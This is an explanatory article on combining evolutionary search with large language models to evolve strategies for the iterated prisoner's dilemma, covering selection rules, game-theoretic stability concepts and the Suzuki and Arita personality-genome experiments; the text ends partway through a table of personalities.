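# Can evolutionary algorithms combined with large language models produce stable cooperative strategies?

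## How evolutionary search works with a language model in the loop

An evolutionary algorithm is a search procedure that repeatedly varies a population of candidates and keeps or copies the better ones. A candidate can be anything a computer can store and score, such as a design for a walking robot, a timetable or a strategy for a game. Since about 2022, researchers have built large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, into these procedures, mostly to write and rewrite computer programs. A smaller body of work applies the combination to social dilemmas, which are games where each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Some of the populations in that work evolve to cooperate. Whether their cooperation survives new strategies, mistakes or bad luck depends heavily on how the search works, including seemingly minor details such as how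 many players are replaced each generation.

### The loop

The procedure starts from a population, which a researcher writes by hand or generates automatically. Each member receives a fitness score. Members with high fitness survive or leave copies, and the others disappear. Some of the copies are changed so that the next round has new members to score. The cycle repeats for a set number of generations or until the population stops changing.

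The genome is the description of a candidate that a parent passes to its copies. It may be a string of bits, a program, a sentence or just a label. The mutation operator is any procedure that turns a parent's genome into a changed one. Selection can only choose among the variants that mutation produces, so a poor mutation operator limits the whole search.

This was a problem for computer programs for decades. Genetic programming, the branch of the field that evolves code, traditionally makes random edits, and a random edit to working code usually breaks it. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) compared random edits with edits from a language model in *Evolution through Large Models*. They took a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, put up to five bugs in it, and counted how often a single mutation fixed them all. The success rate of random mutation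 fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with five bugs it never succeeded in 100,000 trials. A fairly small language model, trained on human programmers' changes to their files, could fix all five in one step. The repair needs several matching changes at once, which a human editor would make but random mutation almost never produces.

### What the language model does

A language model can be used for other parts of evolutionary search besides mutation, and the experiments on cooperation differ a lot in which parts they use it for.

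Suzuki and Arita (2023), in *An Evolutionary Model of Personality Traits Related to Cooperative Behavior*, use a language model to translate genomes into behaviour and to mutate them. Each genome is an English sentence of about a dozen words describing a personality. To translate it, they give the model the sentence, the rules of the game and a record of the last two rounds, and ask for the next move. Two players with two possible moves over two rounds give 16 possible records, so 16 answers make up a complete strategy, which an ordinary program can then play without the model. To mutate a sentence, they ask the model to rephrase it slightly to be more cooperative or more selfish.

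In other work, the model writes only the initial strategies. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked models for aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies in plain English, then had a model translate each description into a Python function. Selection then acts on these functions without changing them. They chose this approach because models that had to choose one move at a time often failed to notice simple patterns, such as an opponent mirroring their own moves, and because a person can read and test a written strategy before anyone uses it.

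A model can also play the game itself. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), the model writes a strategy at the start of each generation, then makes every decision in the game with that strategy in its prompt. This requires a model call for every decision. It also makes it less clear what selection acts on, because the same written strategy may not produce the same move twice. The model's last role is recombination, in which it receives two or more parent strategies in its prompt and writes one child that draws on them.

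If a population only copies strategies from a ready-made set, it can never contain a strategy outside that set. Having a language model keep rewriting the strategies makes new ones possible, but the model's tendencies then shape the outcome alongside selection. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) found in *Mutation Without Variation* that repeated rewriting tends to return to a few program forms even when nothing selects for them.

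### The prisoner's dilemma

Many of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. With the usual payoffs, which Willis and colleagues also use, the player named on the left earns:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the opponent does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. But if both defect, each scores 1, when they could have scored 3 each by cooperating.

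In a single round there is no way around this. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma the same two players meet many times, and a strategy becomes a rule that gives the next move for any history of earlier ones. A defection now can cost something later. Four strategies come up constantly:

- Always defect.
- Always cooperate.
- Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's previous move.
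- Win-stay lose-shift, which also starts by cooperating. It repeats its own last move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0.

Suppose a population has four members, one of each kind, and everyone plays everyone else for ten rounds. Any two of the three strategies that start by cooperating will cooperate throughout and earn 30 points each. Their scores differ only in the matches against always defect. Always cooperate earns 0 points in that match, and always defect earns 50. Tit for tat loses the first round and defects from then on, so it earns 9 points to always defect's 14. Win-stay lose-shift does worse than tit for tat because it cooperates in every other round. It earns 0 for cooperating and switches to defection, then earns 1, which also counts as a loss, and switches back.

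| Points earned | Against always defect | Against tit for tat | Against win-stay lose-shift | Against always cooperate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | – | 14 | 30 | 50 | 94 |
| Tit for tat | 9 | – | 30 | 30 | 69 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 5 | 30 | – | 30 | 65 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 30 | 30 | – | 60 |

### Selection rules

Always defect has won the first generation. How much it gains from that depends on the selection rule.

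Fitness-proportional copying fills each place in the next generation with a copy of a current member, chosen with probability equal to its fitness divided by the total fitness. Suzuki and Arita use this rule under its common name, roulette-wheel selection. Here the scores add up to 288, so always defect fills each place with probability 94/288, about 33%, and always cooperate with 60/288, about 21%. The advantage is mild, since on average always defect has 1.3 copies in the next generation and always cooperate 0.8. But because all four places are refilled at once, chance can have a large effect. About once in 90 tries, the next generation would consist entirely of always defect.

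*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* keeps the top-scoring half of the population, which leaves less to chance than roulette-wheel selection. Under this rule, always defect and tit for tat survive, and the other two strategies are eliminated. The size of the margin doesn't matter. Tit for tat survives because it scored four points more than win-stay lose-shift, although a roulette wheel would have given the two almost equal chances.

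The Moran process, a model from population genetics, changes one member at a time. One player reproduces, drawn with probability proportional to fitness, and its copy replaces a player drawn uniformly at random. In the example a copy of always defect replaces always cooperate with probability 0.33 × 0.25, or about 8%. One step in four changes nothing, because the copy replaces its own parent. Without mutation the process always ends in fixation, the point at which every member has the same genome, and a type that has died out cannot return. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, add a setting for how much the game matters. They define fitness as

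f = 1 − w + wπ

where π is the payoff and w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0 everyone has the same fitness and the population changes by chance alone, which is neutral drift. At w = 1 fitness equals payoff.

Fermi imitation works by comparing two players. One of them looks at another, picked at random, and adopts its strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is the other player's payoff minus its own and β sets the strength of selection. If the payoffs are equal, p is one half. If β is very large, the player almost always copies anyone who did better and almost never anyone who did worse. In between, it sometimes copies a worse strategy. In the example always defect averaged 3.13 points per round and always cooperate 2.00, so with β = 1 the cooperator would copy the defector with probability 0.76, and the defector would copy the cooperator with probability 0.24.

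Selection pressure depends on the payoff scale as much as on β, so two experiments that both report β = 1 can apply quite different pressure. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, set β = 1 but first rescale payoffs to run from 0 to 1. On that scale d cannot exceed 1, and p stays between 0.27 and 0.73. Dividing the example's points per round by 5 puts them on a similar scale and lowers p from 0.76 to 0.56.

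Copying a player that currently earns more may also fail to raise the imitator's own payoff, as *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) points out for both Fermi imitation and the Moran process. If always cooperate, which earns 60 points in the four-player example, copies always defect, the population has two defectors, and each earns 10 + 14 + 30 = 54 points. The imitator loses 6 points, and the player it copied loses 40.

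Replicator dynamics describes a population so large that chance averages out. If x is the share of players using a strategy, f its fitness and F the average fitness of the whole population, then

dx/dt = x(f − F)

so a strategy grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. Take a huge population with a quarter of each of the four strategies. Players now also meet copies of themselves, which helps everyone except always defect, since two defectors earn only 1 a round. Average payoffs per round are then 2.60 for always defect, 2.475 for tit for tat, 2.375 for win-stay lose-shift and 2.25 for always cooperate, around a mean of 2.425. The first two grow and the last two shrink. *Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics* (2008) matches the Moran process and Fermi imitation each to a form of this equation for very large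 populations. The experiments with language models mostly use populations small enough for chance to matter, so the equation is a guide to the direction of selection there and a poor forecast of any single run.

### From *Evolution through Large Models* to AlphaEvolve

Most of the engineering behind these experiments comes from work unrelated to games. After the bug-fixing test, Lehman and colleagues ran their mutation operator in a full evolutionary loop. The genomes were Python programs that each designed a two-dimensional walking robot made of masses and springs, and fitness was the distance the robot covered on flat ground. They used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates into a grid by their characteristics and keeps only the best one in each cell. Their grid had 1,728 cells, based on the robot's height, width and mass. A new robot entered the grid if its cell was empty or it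 walked farther than the robot already there. The runs started from a few simple hand-written designs and filled most of the grid in about a million evaluations each, even though the model had not seen this domain in training.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied the method to open problems in mathematics. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, evolved one short function inside a fixed program. Each prompt contained two earlier versions of the function, sorted by score, and the model wrote the next one, so mutation and recombination happened in a single step. To keep the population varied, they divided it into islands that evolved separately. They periodically cleared the worst half of the islands and restarted them with functions from the surviving islands. After about a million samples from the model,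 they had found, among other results, a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, larger than any known before.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) followed in May 2025. It evolved whole files of up to hundreds of lines instead of a short function, used stronger models, and needed thousands of samples rather than the millions FunSearch had needed. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Google engineer Tamulevičius has since announced that the system is generally available to Google's cloud customers.

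Open versions appeared quickly. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four other systems. OpenEvolve resembles MAP-Elites, GEPA uses lessons written in plain language to guide mutations, ShinkaEvolve rejects programs too similar to existing ones, and EvoX adjusts its own search strategy during a run. All four propose a program, evaluate it and feed the result back into the search.

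### Fixed and population-dependent fitness

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a language model that generates programs and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, that scores them. The evaluator normally stays the same for the whole run. A matrix algorithm that needs 48 multiplications needs 48 whatever else is in the database, so the system can record its best result and measure improvement against it. MAP-Elites also needs scores to stay valid, because it compares new programs with scores it stored much earlier.

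In a game, a strategy's score can change when the other players change. If the top half of the four players survives and each survivor is copied once, the second generation has two players using always defect and two using tit for tat. Each defector now earns 10 points from the other defector and 14 from each tit for tat player, for a total of 38. Each tit for tat player earns 30 from the other tit for tat player and 9 from each defector, for a total of 48. Always defect won the first generation but comes last in the second with the same rule, because 80 of its 94 points came from the two players that were eliminated.

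When the same two strategies meet in a very large population, which one scores higher depends on how common each is. If a share x of the players use tit for tat and the rest defect, a tit for tat player averages 30x + 9(1 − x) points per ten-round match and a defector averages 14x + 10(1 − x). The two averages are equal at x = 1/17, or about 6%. Selection favours defection below that share and tit for tat above it.

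Traulsen and Hauert call selection with fixed fitness values "constant selection". The Moran process originally used constant selection. According to *Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics*, Nowak, Taylor, Fudenberg and Sasaki later made fitness depend on the population's composition so that the process could describe games.

When fitness depends on the population, selection can also make everyone worse off. In a large population of unconditional cooperators and defectors, the defectors score higher at every mix, so their share grows and the average payoff falls from 3 towards 1. Each step rewards the higher scorer, as AlphaEvolve's loop does, but under constant selection the same rule would raise the average. This difference is the main reason good results in mathematics and engineering are weak evidence that the method will produce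 cooperation.

Some recent work falls between the two cases. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) notes that most evolution with language models is static optimization, and studies a competitive alternative using Core War, a programming game in which small programs try to crash each other in shared memory. Evolving programs against one fixed opponent produced specialists. Together they beat or tied 283 of 294 human-written programs, but a typical one beat only about 28%. When each new program had to face every earlier champion, the programs became more general from round to round. However, the earlier champions stay fixed, so they cannot adapt to new programs, and each champion added to the growing list changes the average opponent less than the one before.

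In a social dilemma, a strategy's score depends on the other strategies in the population. When a cooperative strategy spreads, it changes the payoffs of every other strategy, including ones the mutation operator has yet to produce. A defector, for example, does best among unconditional cooperators. A high score in the current population is therefore weak evidence of stability, and game theorists use separate tests to measure how a common strategy fares against a rare newcomer.

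## What it means for a cooperative strategy to be stable

In the 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that tit for tat is evolutionarily stable. Other researchers soon proved that no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, these results do not conflict because they rely on slightly different definitions of stability. Researchers still use "stability" for several properties, and a strategy can have one of them without the others.

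The definitions of stability compare a resident, the strategy that nearly everyone in a population plays, with a mutant, a rare newcomer. V(A, B) is the total payoff strategy A earns in a match against B. While mutants are rare, nearly every opponent is a resident, so a resident A earns about V(A, A) and a mutant B earns about V(B, A).

- A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no mutant earns more against it than it earns against itself, so V(A, A) ≥ V(B, A) for every B.
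- It is an evolutionarily stable strategy, a concept that *Game theory in biology* traces to Maynard Smith and Price in 1973, if every rare mutant earns less. Either V(A, A) > V(B, A), or the two are equal and the resident does better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself, V(A, B) > V(B, B).
- It resists a listed set of mutants if it passes one of these tests for every strategy on the list. Anything off the list remains untested.
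- It has reached fixation if every member of a finite population plays it.
- Cooperation has a high long-run share if most moves over a long run are cooperative, even though the strategies behind them come and go.

Fixation alone is weak evidence of stability, since it only means that the rival strategies have died out. The chance that a single new mutant takes over the whole population is more informative. In a population of N, a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage takes over with probability 1/N, so if selection protects the resident strategy, a mutant's chance should be lower than 1/N.

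### Tit for tat against defectors

Whether cooperation can last depends partly on how a match ends. In a match of exactly ten rounds, a player who follows tit for tat for nine rounds and then defects earns 32 points against tit for tat, two more than tit for tat earns against itself. Once everyone defects in round ten, defecting in round nine also earns more, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round. Theorists usually avoid this by making the end uncertain. After each round the match continues with probability δ, so the expected length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds.

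With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two tit-for-tat players expect 3/(1 − δ) points each. Always defect earns 5 in the first round against tit for tat and 1 in every later round. Tit for tat therefore holds its ground if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. At exactly one half both earn 6 points.

A mutant that alternates between defecting and cooperating is more dangerous to tit for tat than always defect. It defects first and earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − δ²). At δ = 0.6, tit for tat earns 7.5 points against itself, always defect earns 6.5 and the alternating player earns 7.8. An experimenter who tested only always defect would wrongly call tit for tat stable at that setting. Tit for tat resists the alternating player only when δ ≥ 2/3.

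García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give a way to check every possible mutant at once. Their algorithm works out the best reply to a strategy from the number of situations the strategy can be in. Tit for tat has only two, since it is either about to cooperate or about to defect. Let a and b be the most an opponent can still earn from each:

a = max(3 + δa, 5 + δb)

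b = max(0 + δa, 1 + δb)

The first option in each line is to cooperate and the second is to defect. At δ = 0.9 the solution is a = 30 and b = 27. Tit for tat earns 30 against itself, so no other strategy can do better against it, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. The method works for any deterministic strategy with a finite number of internal states, including many of the programs that language models write for these games.

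### How always cooperate lets defectors in

A match with δ = 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average, and the expected totals for tit for tat, always cooperate and always defect are the same as in the ten-round matches described earlier. Tit for tat and always cooperate earn 30 points whether they play each other or themselves. Selection therefore favors neither over the other, and the share of always cooperate rises and falls by chance. In a population of ten, a single unconditional cooperator has a one-in-ten chance of eventually taking over.

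Suppose unconditional cooperators have drifted to a share c of the population, the rest play tit for tat, and a defector appears. The defector earns 50 points from each unconditional cooperator and 14 from each tit-for-tat player, an average of 50c + 14(1 − c), while everyone else earns about 30. The defector therefore does better once c exceeds about 44% (4/9). As defectors spread, the unconditional cooperators lose most. If tit for tat still makes up more than about 6% of the population once the unconditional cooperators are gone, it can recover; otherwise defection takes over.

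Tit for tat is neutrally stable, meaning that no rare mutant outperforms it. Always defect therefore cannot invade a population of tit-for-tat players directly, but it can once a neutral mutant has spread. Game theorists call this an indirect invasion, and neutral stability does not prevent it.

Populations can move away from defection in the same way. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the example of suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its opponent. Among defectors it always defects, so it earns the same as they do and can become more common by chance. A strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and copies afterwards then earns 27 points from each suspicious player and 8.1 from each defector, while these two types earn 10 from one another. The new strategy can spread once suspicious tit for tat makes up more than about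 10% of the population.

### Mistakes

So far every player has carried out its strategy perfectly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and the two take turns defecting. A further mistake can turn this alternation into mutual cooperation or mutual defection with equal probability, and from mutual defection a mistake leads back to alternation. In a long match the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible outcomes. The average payoff is

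(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25

which is what two players would earn by tossing coins. The result holds for any error rate above zero and below one half. Rarer mistakes delay the first breakdown and also delay every recovery, so the long-run average doesn't change. With an error rate of 1% per move, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds.

Mistakes also speed up the shift from tit for tat to always cooperate. In a long match, an unconditional cooperator earns about 3 per round from tit-for-tat players because it doesn't retaliate, while tit-for-tat players earn 2.25 from each other. Always cooperate therefore spreads by selection instead of relying on chance, as it does without mistakes. For a population of 100 with 1% errors, *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* describes the likely path of evolution as a cycle from always defect to tit for tat, then to always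 cooperate and back to always defect.

Other strategies repair mistakes better. Two players using win-stay lose-shift take two rounds to recover from an accidental defection. The defector earns 5 and defects again, while its partner earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation. Generous tit for tat forgives some defections at random. With these payoffs, the formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy for the most generosity that doesn't reward exploiters gives min(1 − 2/3, 2/4), or one defection in three. The entry itself gives 25%, which doesn't match its formula.

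### Why no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable

Every resident strategy A has the same problem as tit for tat. A twin strategy, B, can behave exactly like A in matches with A and with itself, and differ only in how it would respond to moves that neither ever makes. All their payoffs are then equal, so V(A, B) = V(B, B), and A fails Maynard Smith and Price's test, which requires a strict advantage.

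*No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) shows that a twin that behaves identically to A can still harm A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, the paper's test of stability lets A tie with a twin as long as the twin never does better than A against any other strategy. No pure strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma passes even this test.

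For example, tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, can outscore tit for tat. The two strategies always cooperate with each other and score equally until a few players of suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round, arrive. Tit for tat answers that defection and falls into alternating retaliation, which earns it 23.7 points at δ = 0.9. Tit for two tats does not retaliate, so both players cooperate from the second round onwards and it earns 27. It therefore gains on tit for tat as long as suspicious players keep appearing.

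The same construction works against any resident that opens with cooperation. The intruder defects in the first round. If the resident retaliates, the intruder is chosen to cooperate for ever with players who forgave it and defect for ever against the rest. If the resident forgives, the intruder is chosen to reward retaliation instead. Either way, a twin that differs from the resident only in its reply to that first defection earns more than the resident, provided the match is likely enough to continue for the later rounds to outweigh the second round.

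The argument requires pure strategies, which prescribe a definite move after every history. It also requires that players make no mistakes, that matches are long enough, and that every conceivable strategy is available as a mutant. Boyd himself dropped the no-mistakes condition in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989). If players sometimes err, every history occurs now and then, so twins no longer earn exactly the same payoff. He found that a strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Both a modified tit for tat and always defect have this property.

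*Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* suggests that the impossibility result is an artifact of assuming players never make mistakes. If every strategy must keep at least a small probability of making either move, exactly three strategies that remember one round are evolutionarily stable: win-stay lose-shift, always defect, and a "grudge" strategy that cooperates only after mutual cooperation. Stable strategies can therefore exist, but this settles little about cooperation because always defect is one of them. Win-stay lose-shift also has no safety margin with the payoffs used here. A defector facing it alternates between earning 5 and 1, for an average of 3, which is what win-stay lose-shift players earn from each other.

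### Cycles in simulated populations

An indirect invasion needs the right mutants to arrive in the right order, so it could be possible in theory but rare in practice. García and van Veelen tested this with simulated populations of finite automata, which are simple machines with internal states. Each state specifies a move, the next state if the opponent cooperates, and the next state if the opponent defects. A mutation adds or deletes a state, or changes a move or a transition. There is no limit on the number of states, and mutations can eventually turn any automaton into any other.

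The populations started with the always-defect strategy, used roulette-wheel selection and mutated with probability 0.0001. Matches lasted four rounds on average, and the temptation payoff was 4 instead of 5. Average payoffs swung between the levels for mutual defection and mutual cooperation in populations of both 512 and 1,024.

To see what caused the swings, they recorded which strategies made up at least 90% of the population, a threshold that filters out mutants that appear and vanish. They then checked whether the population left each equilibrium through an indirect invasion, in which a neutral mutant is followed by an advantageous one. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, had found that indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of exits in populations above 500, and up to all of them in populations of 1,000. Large populations spent nearly all their time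 at Nash equilibria but still moved from one to another, so reaching an equilibrium did not guarantee that a population would stay there.

*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that cleverer strategies would not stop the cycles, since they have neutral twins too. It argues that how new strategies arise matters more for the level of cooperation than how clever they are. Likewise, a more capable language model may write better strategies, but that alone doesn't make them stable.

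Many earlier simulations were too short to show a collapse. Fogel's 1993 study, for example, evolved cooperation from a population of defectors, but most of its runs lasted only 200 generations. Lindgren's 1991 simulations, some as long as 90,000 generations, did show cycles.

### How much invasion cooperation can withstand

Even if every strategy is vulnerable to some invaders, some strategies are more vulnerable than others. Bendor and Swistak (1997), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, compared strategies by their minimal stabilising frequency, the smallest share of the population at which a strategy can survive any group of invaders. No strategy can withstand every group of invaders that makes up half the population, so the lowest possible frequency is one half. For strategies that are never the first to defect and always retaliate at once, such as tit for tat, the frequency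 approaches one half as matches get longer.

Pure defection is the least robust. In ten-round matches, always defect must make up more than 94% of the population to be safe even when tit for tat is the only other strategy. Bendor and Swistak think this partly vindicates Axelrod, because it gives retaliatory cooperation an advantage over defection even though neither is evolutionarily stable.

The advantage is smaller than it looks because the result covers only a single invasion and assumes that nobody makes mistakes. A series of small neutral invasions can reduce the resident strategy to less than half of the population, at which point a larger group could overthrow it. When players do make mistakes, even a tiny group of tit-for-tat players with a lower error rate can displace the residents.

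### Cooperation without a permanent winner

A population can keep cooperating even if none of its strategies lasts. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) simulates populations of up to 100,000 players using Fermi imitation. A strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round, or sixteen for players with longer memories. Each player has a small probability of replacing its strategy with a random one. In most of the simulations, each number in the new strategy is equally likely to be almost 0, almost 1, or anywhere in between.

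Payoffs stayed low in many prisoner's dilemmas with 100 players and a mutation rate of 0.0001, but with 1,000 players and a rate of 0.01, they reached the maximum in every prisoner's dilemma in the study. Large populations also cooperated when helpers gave up as much as 99.7% of what the other player gained.

Nowak found that cooperation usually breaks down because reciprocators drift towards leniency, as in the tit-for-tat example. In a large population, frequent mutation slows this drift by maintaining a variety of strategies. With 1,000 players under strong selection, the population cooperated nearly all the time at mutation rates between 0.005 and 0.05, but spent more time defecting than cooperating at rates below 0.0001. With 100 players, more mutation instead shortened the periods of cooperation. Too much mutation is harmful at any population size because it overwhelms selection.

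This high long-run share of cooperation is compatible with what García and van Veelen found. They asked whether any one strategy can remain dominant, while Nowak measured what the population earns as strategies replace one another. His players also have far fewer strategies than unlimited automata do, so his results don't show that varied populations would be as resilient against every possible mutant. For a practical purpose such as keeping a group of software agents productive, the long-run share may well be the more useful measure. But it depends on the population size and mutation rate, so a researcher can't infer it from the winning strategy.

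### Why the supply of mutants decides the verdict

In Nowak's study, few games reached their maximum payoff when he drew the probabilities evenly between 0 and 1. Mutation that produces probabilities near 0 or 1 favours neither cooperation nor defection, but it creates more strategies that react reliably, such as tit for tat, and these are the ones that can break up a population of defectors.

Older simulations also produced different winning cooperative strategies, in large part because they allowed different mutants. In 1992, Nowak and Sigmund let players react only to their opponent's last move. Most populations ended in defection, but if the starting set included a strategy very close to tit for tat, generous tit for tat won. A year later they also let players react to their own last move, and 90% of runs reached steady cooperation, mostly with strategies close to win-stay lose-shift.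 Linster used 26 simple automata that made no mistakes, and the most successful was a strategy that cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever.

Adding strategies can also change whether a population settles or keeps cycling. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) examined matches of known length, where backward induction favours defection. With a simple set of strategies and little mutation, the population settled at a stable point. Adding strategies that respond differently to unexpected moves produced lasting cycles for some payoffs, in which cooperators returned after each period of defection.

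Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026), in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, found a case where including strategies that an earlier model had omitted helps cooperation. In their single-round game, each player can first signal an intention to cooperate, which doesn't reduce their payoff or commit them to cooperating. A strategy specifies whether to signal, what to do if the other player signals and what to do if they don't, which makes eight strategies. The earlier model included four of these. When players interacted only with neighbours on a grid, cooperation stayed high up to a dilemma strength of about 0.3 with all eight strategies, compared with about 0.15 with four.

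One of the missing strategies accounted for much of the difference. Players using it never signal, defect against those who do, and cooperate with those who don't. In mild dilemmas, this strategy displaces unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors displace it, players who cooperate only after a signal displace the defectors, and unconditional cooperators then displace those players. Cooperation survives because this cycle repeats. In populations without neighbourhoods, defection prevailed when the full set of strategies was included. Song and colleagues point out that their list of strategies is complete only for this game, which has two signals and no misunderstandings.

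Many studies can test a strategy against only a limited list of rivals. Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, tested a strategy that infers its opponent's behaviour from past moves and imitates it. It resisted invasion by many strategies that react to the last move, but its success depended on which other strategies were in the pool. It came to dominate when ordinary tit for tat was absent.

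Experiments with language models have this problem too, though it is harder to see. García and van Veelen's mutation scheme can reach every automaton, and Nowak's samples from a known distribution, but a language model does neither. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky's finding about recurring program forms suggests that a model may never write some strategies, and nobody can list the missing ones in advance. Axelrod's tournaments are also so widely discussed that models have almost certainly seen many descriptions of tit for tat, and probably far fewer of an alternating exploiter.

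The model's suggestions aren't random either. Suzuki and Arita prompt it for a more cooperative or more selfish version of a personality, and a request to make tit for tat more cooperative could easily produce always cooperate. A steady push toward always cooperate would then replace the slow drift that begins an indirect invasion. A language model can also make several matching changes to a program at once, so it may find exploiters that random edits would take a very long time to reach.

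A cooperative population may look misleadingly stable because the language model never generates the strategy that would exploit it, or misleadingly fragile because the model keeps generating lenient variants. A result from one model and one prompt therefore depends on the mutants they produce as well as on the strategy being tested, and a different model could reverse it.

### Tests for the experiments

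The experiments can be judged by how many of these tests their cooperative populations have passed:

- Best reply. Compute the highest payoff that any strategy can earn against the resident. Where exact calculation is impossible, search for an exploiter and report how hard the search was.
- Direct invasion. Add a few copies of known threats, including always defect, an alternating player and, in matches of fixed length, a player who defects in the last round.
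- Indirect invasion. Let a more lenient strategy spread first, then add defectors, and record how much leniency the population can tolerate.
- Mistakes. Reverse a small share of moves at random and measure the average payoff in long matches.
- A different source of mutants. Repeat the run with another language model, another prompt or random edits.
- Time and chance. Run long enough for cooperation to collapse and return, repeat from fresh starting populations of different sizes, and report the share of time spent cooperating.

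## Strategies written as sentences and rewritten by the model

In Suzuki and Arita's personality model, a genome can be a sentence such as "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals." The sentence doesn't specify a move for any round. Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, turns it into moves and rewrites it. The version used has 13 billion parameters, which is small enough to run many trials.

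### From a personality to 16 moves

The population has 30 players, each starting with one of seven personalities that ChatGPT wrote, ranging from selfish to cooperative. Llama 2 chooses the moves, and its prompt labels the two options "Strategy A" and "Strategy B". Two players who both cooperate get $4 each, two who both defect get $1 each, and a player who defects alone gets $5 while the other gets nothing.

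If Llama 2 fails to name a move for one of the 16 possible two-round histories after a set number of attempts, the program picks a move at random. It stores the 16 moves, and any later player with the same sentence uses them.

The stored answers depend partly on chance. Suzuki and Arita generated 50 strategies from each starting personality. Strategies from the most selfish personality cooperated about 10% of the time, and those from the most cooperative about 70%. Personalities at the two extremes gave fairly consistent answers, but the answers from those in between varied from one attempt to the next. The evolving population keeps only the first set of answers, so the same description of an in-between personality could produce different strategies in different trials.

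A trial lasts 1,000 generations. In each generation, every player meets every other for 20 rounds, starting from a random history. Players make the opposite of their intended move 5% of the time. Roulette-wheel selection based on average payoffs then fills the next generation, and each new player has a 5% chance of mutating. When a player mutates, the model rewrites its sentence to sound either more cooperative or more selfish, chosen at random. In one example, the sentence about team efforts became "Collaborative spirit with a dash of self-motivation."

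### Cooperation that rises and collapses

The 2023 preprint reports ten trials and describes one in detail. In that trial, the share of cooperative moves stayed near 0.2 for about 300 generations, rose to about 0.5 by generation 400 and later passed 0.7. It then fell to about 0.1 and was rising again around generation 950.

The version published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024 has 15 trials and describes a different trial, which followed a similar pattern. Cooperation stayed around 0.05 until about generation 300. This was almost complete defection, because with 5% of moves reversed, a population that always tried to defect would still cooperate 5% of the time. Cooperation rose to 0.55 within about 50 generations, slipped to 0.40, and reached 0.75 around generation 850. By about generation 900 it had fallen to 0.15.

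The published strategies show what caused these swings. Every personality below except the fifth dominated the population at some point. The fifth occasionally spread through part of the population during the most cooperative phase, which the sixth dominated.

| Personality | Cooperates after |
|---|---|
| 1. Pursues personal gain consistently, neglecting mutual or group benefits entirely | 1 of 16 histories |
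| 2. Prioritizes collective achievements, personal growth ensues | 8 |
| 3. Prioritizes personal growth, team achievements take a backseat | 6 |
| 4. Prioritizes growth and mutual wins through synergetic collaboration | 11 |
| 5. Values collaboration for personal gain and growth | 6 |
| 6. Thrives in teamwork, prioritizing shared growth and success | 10 |
| 7. Prioritizes personal success and growth at all costs | 6 |

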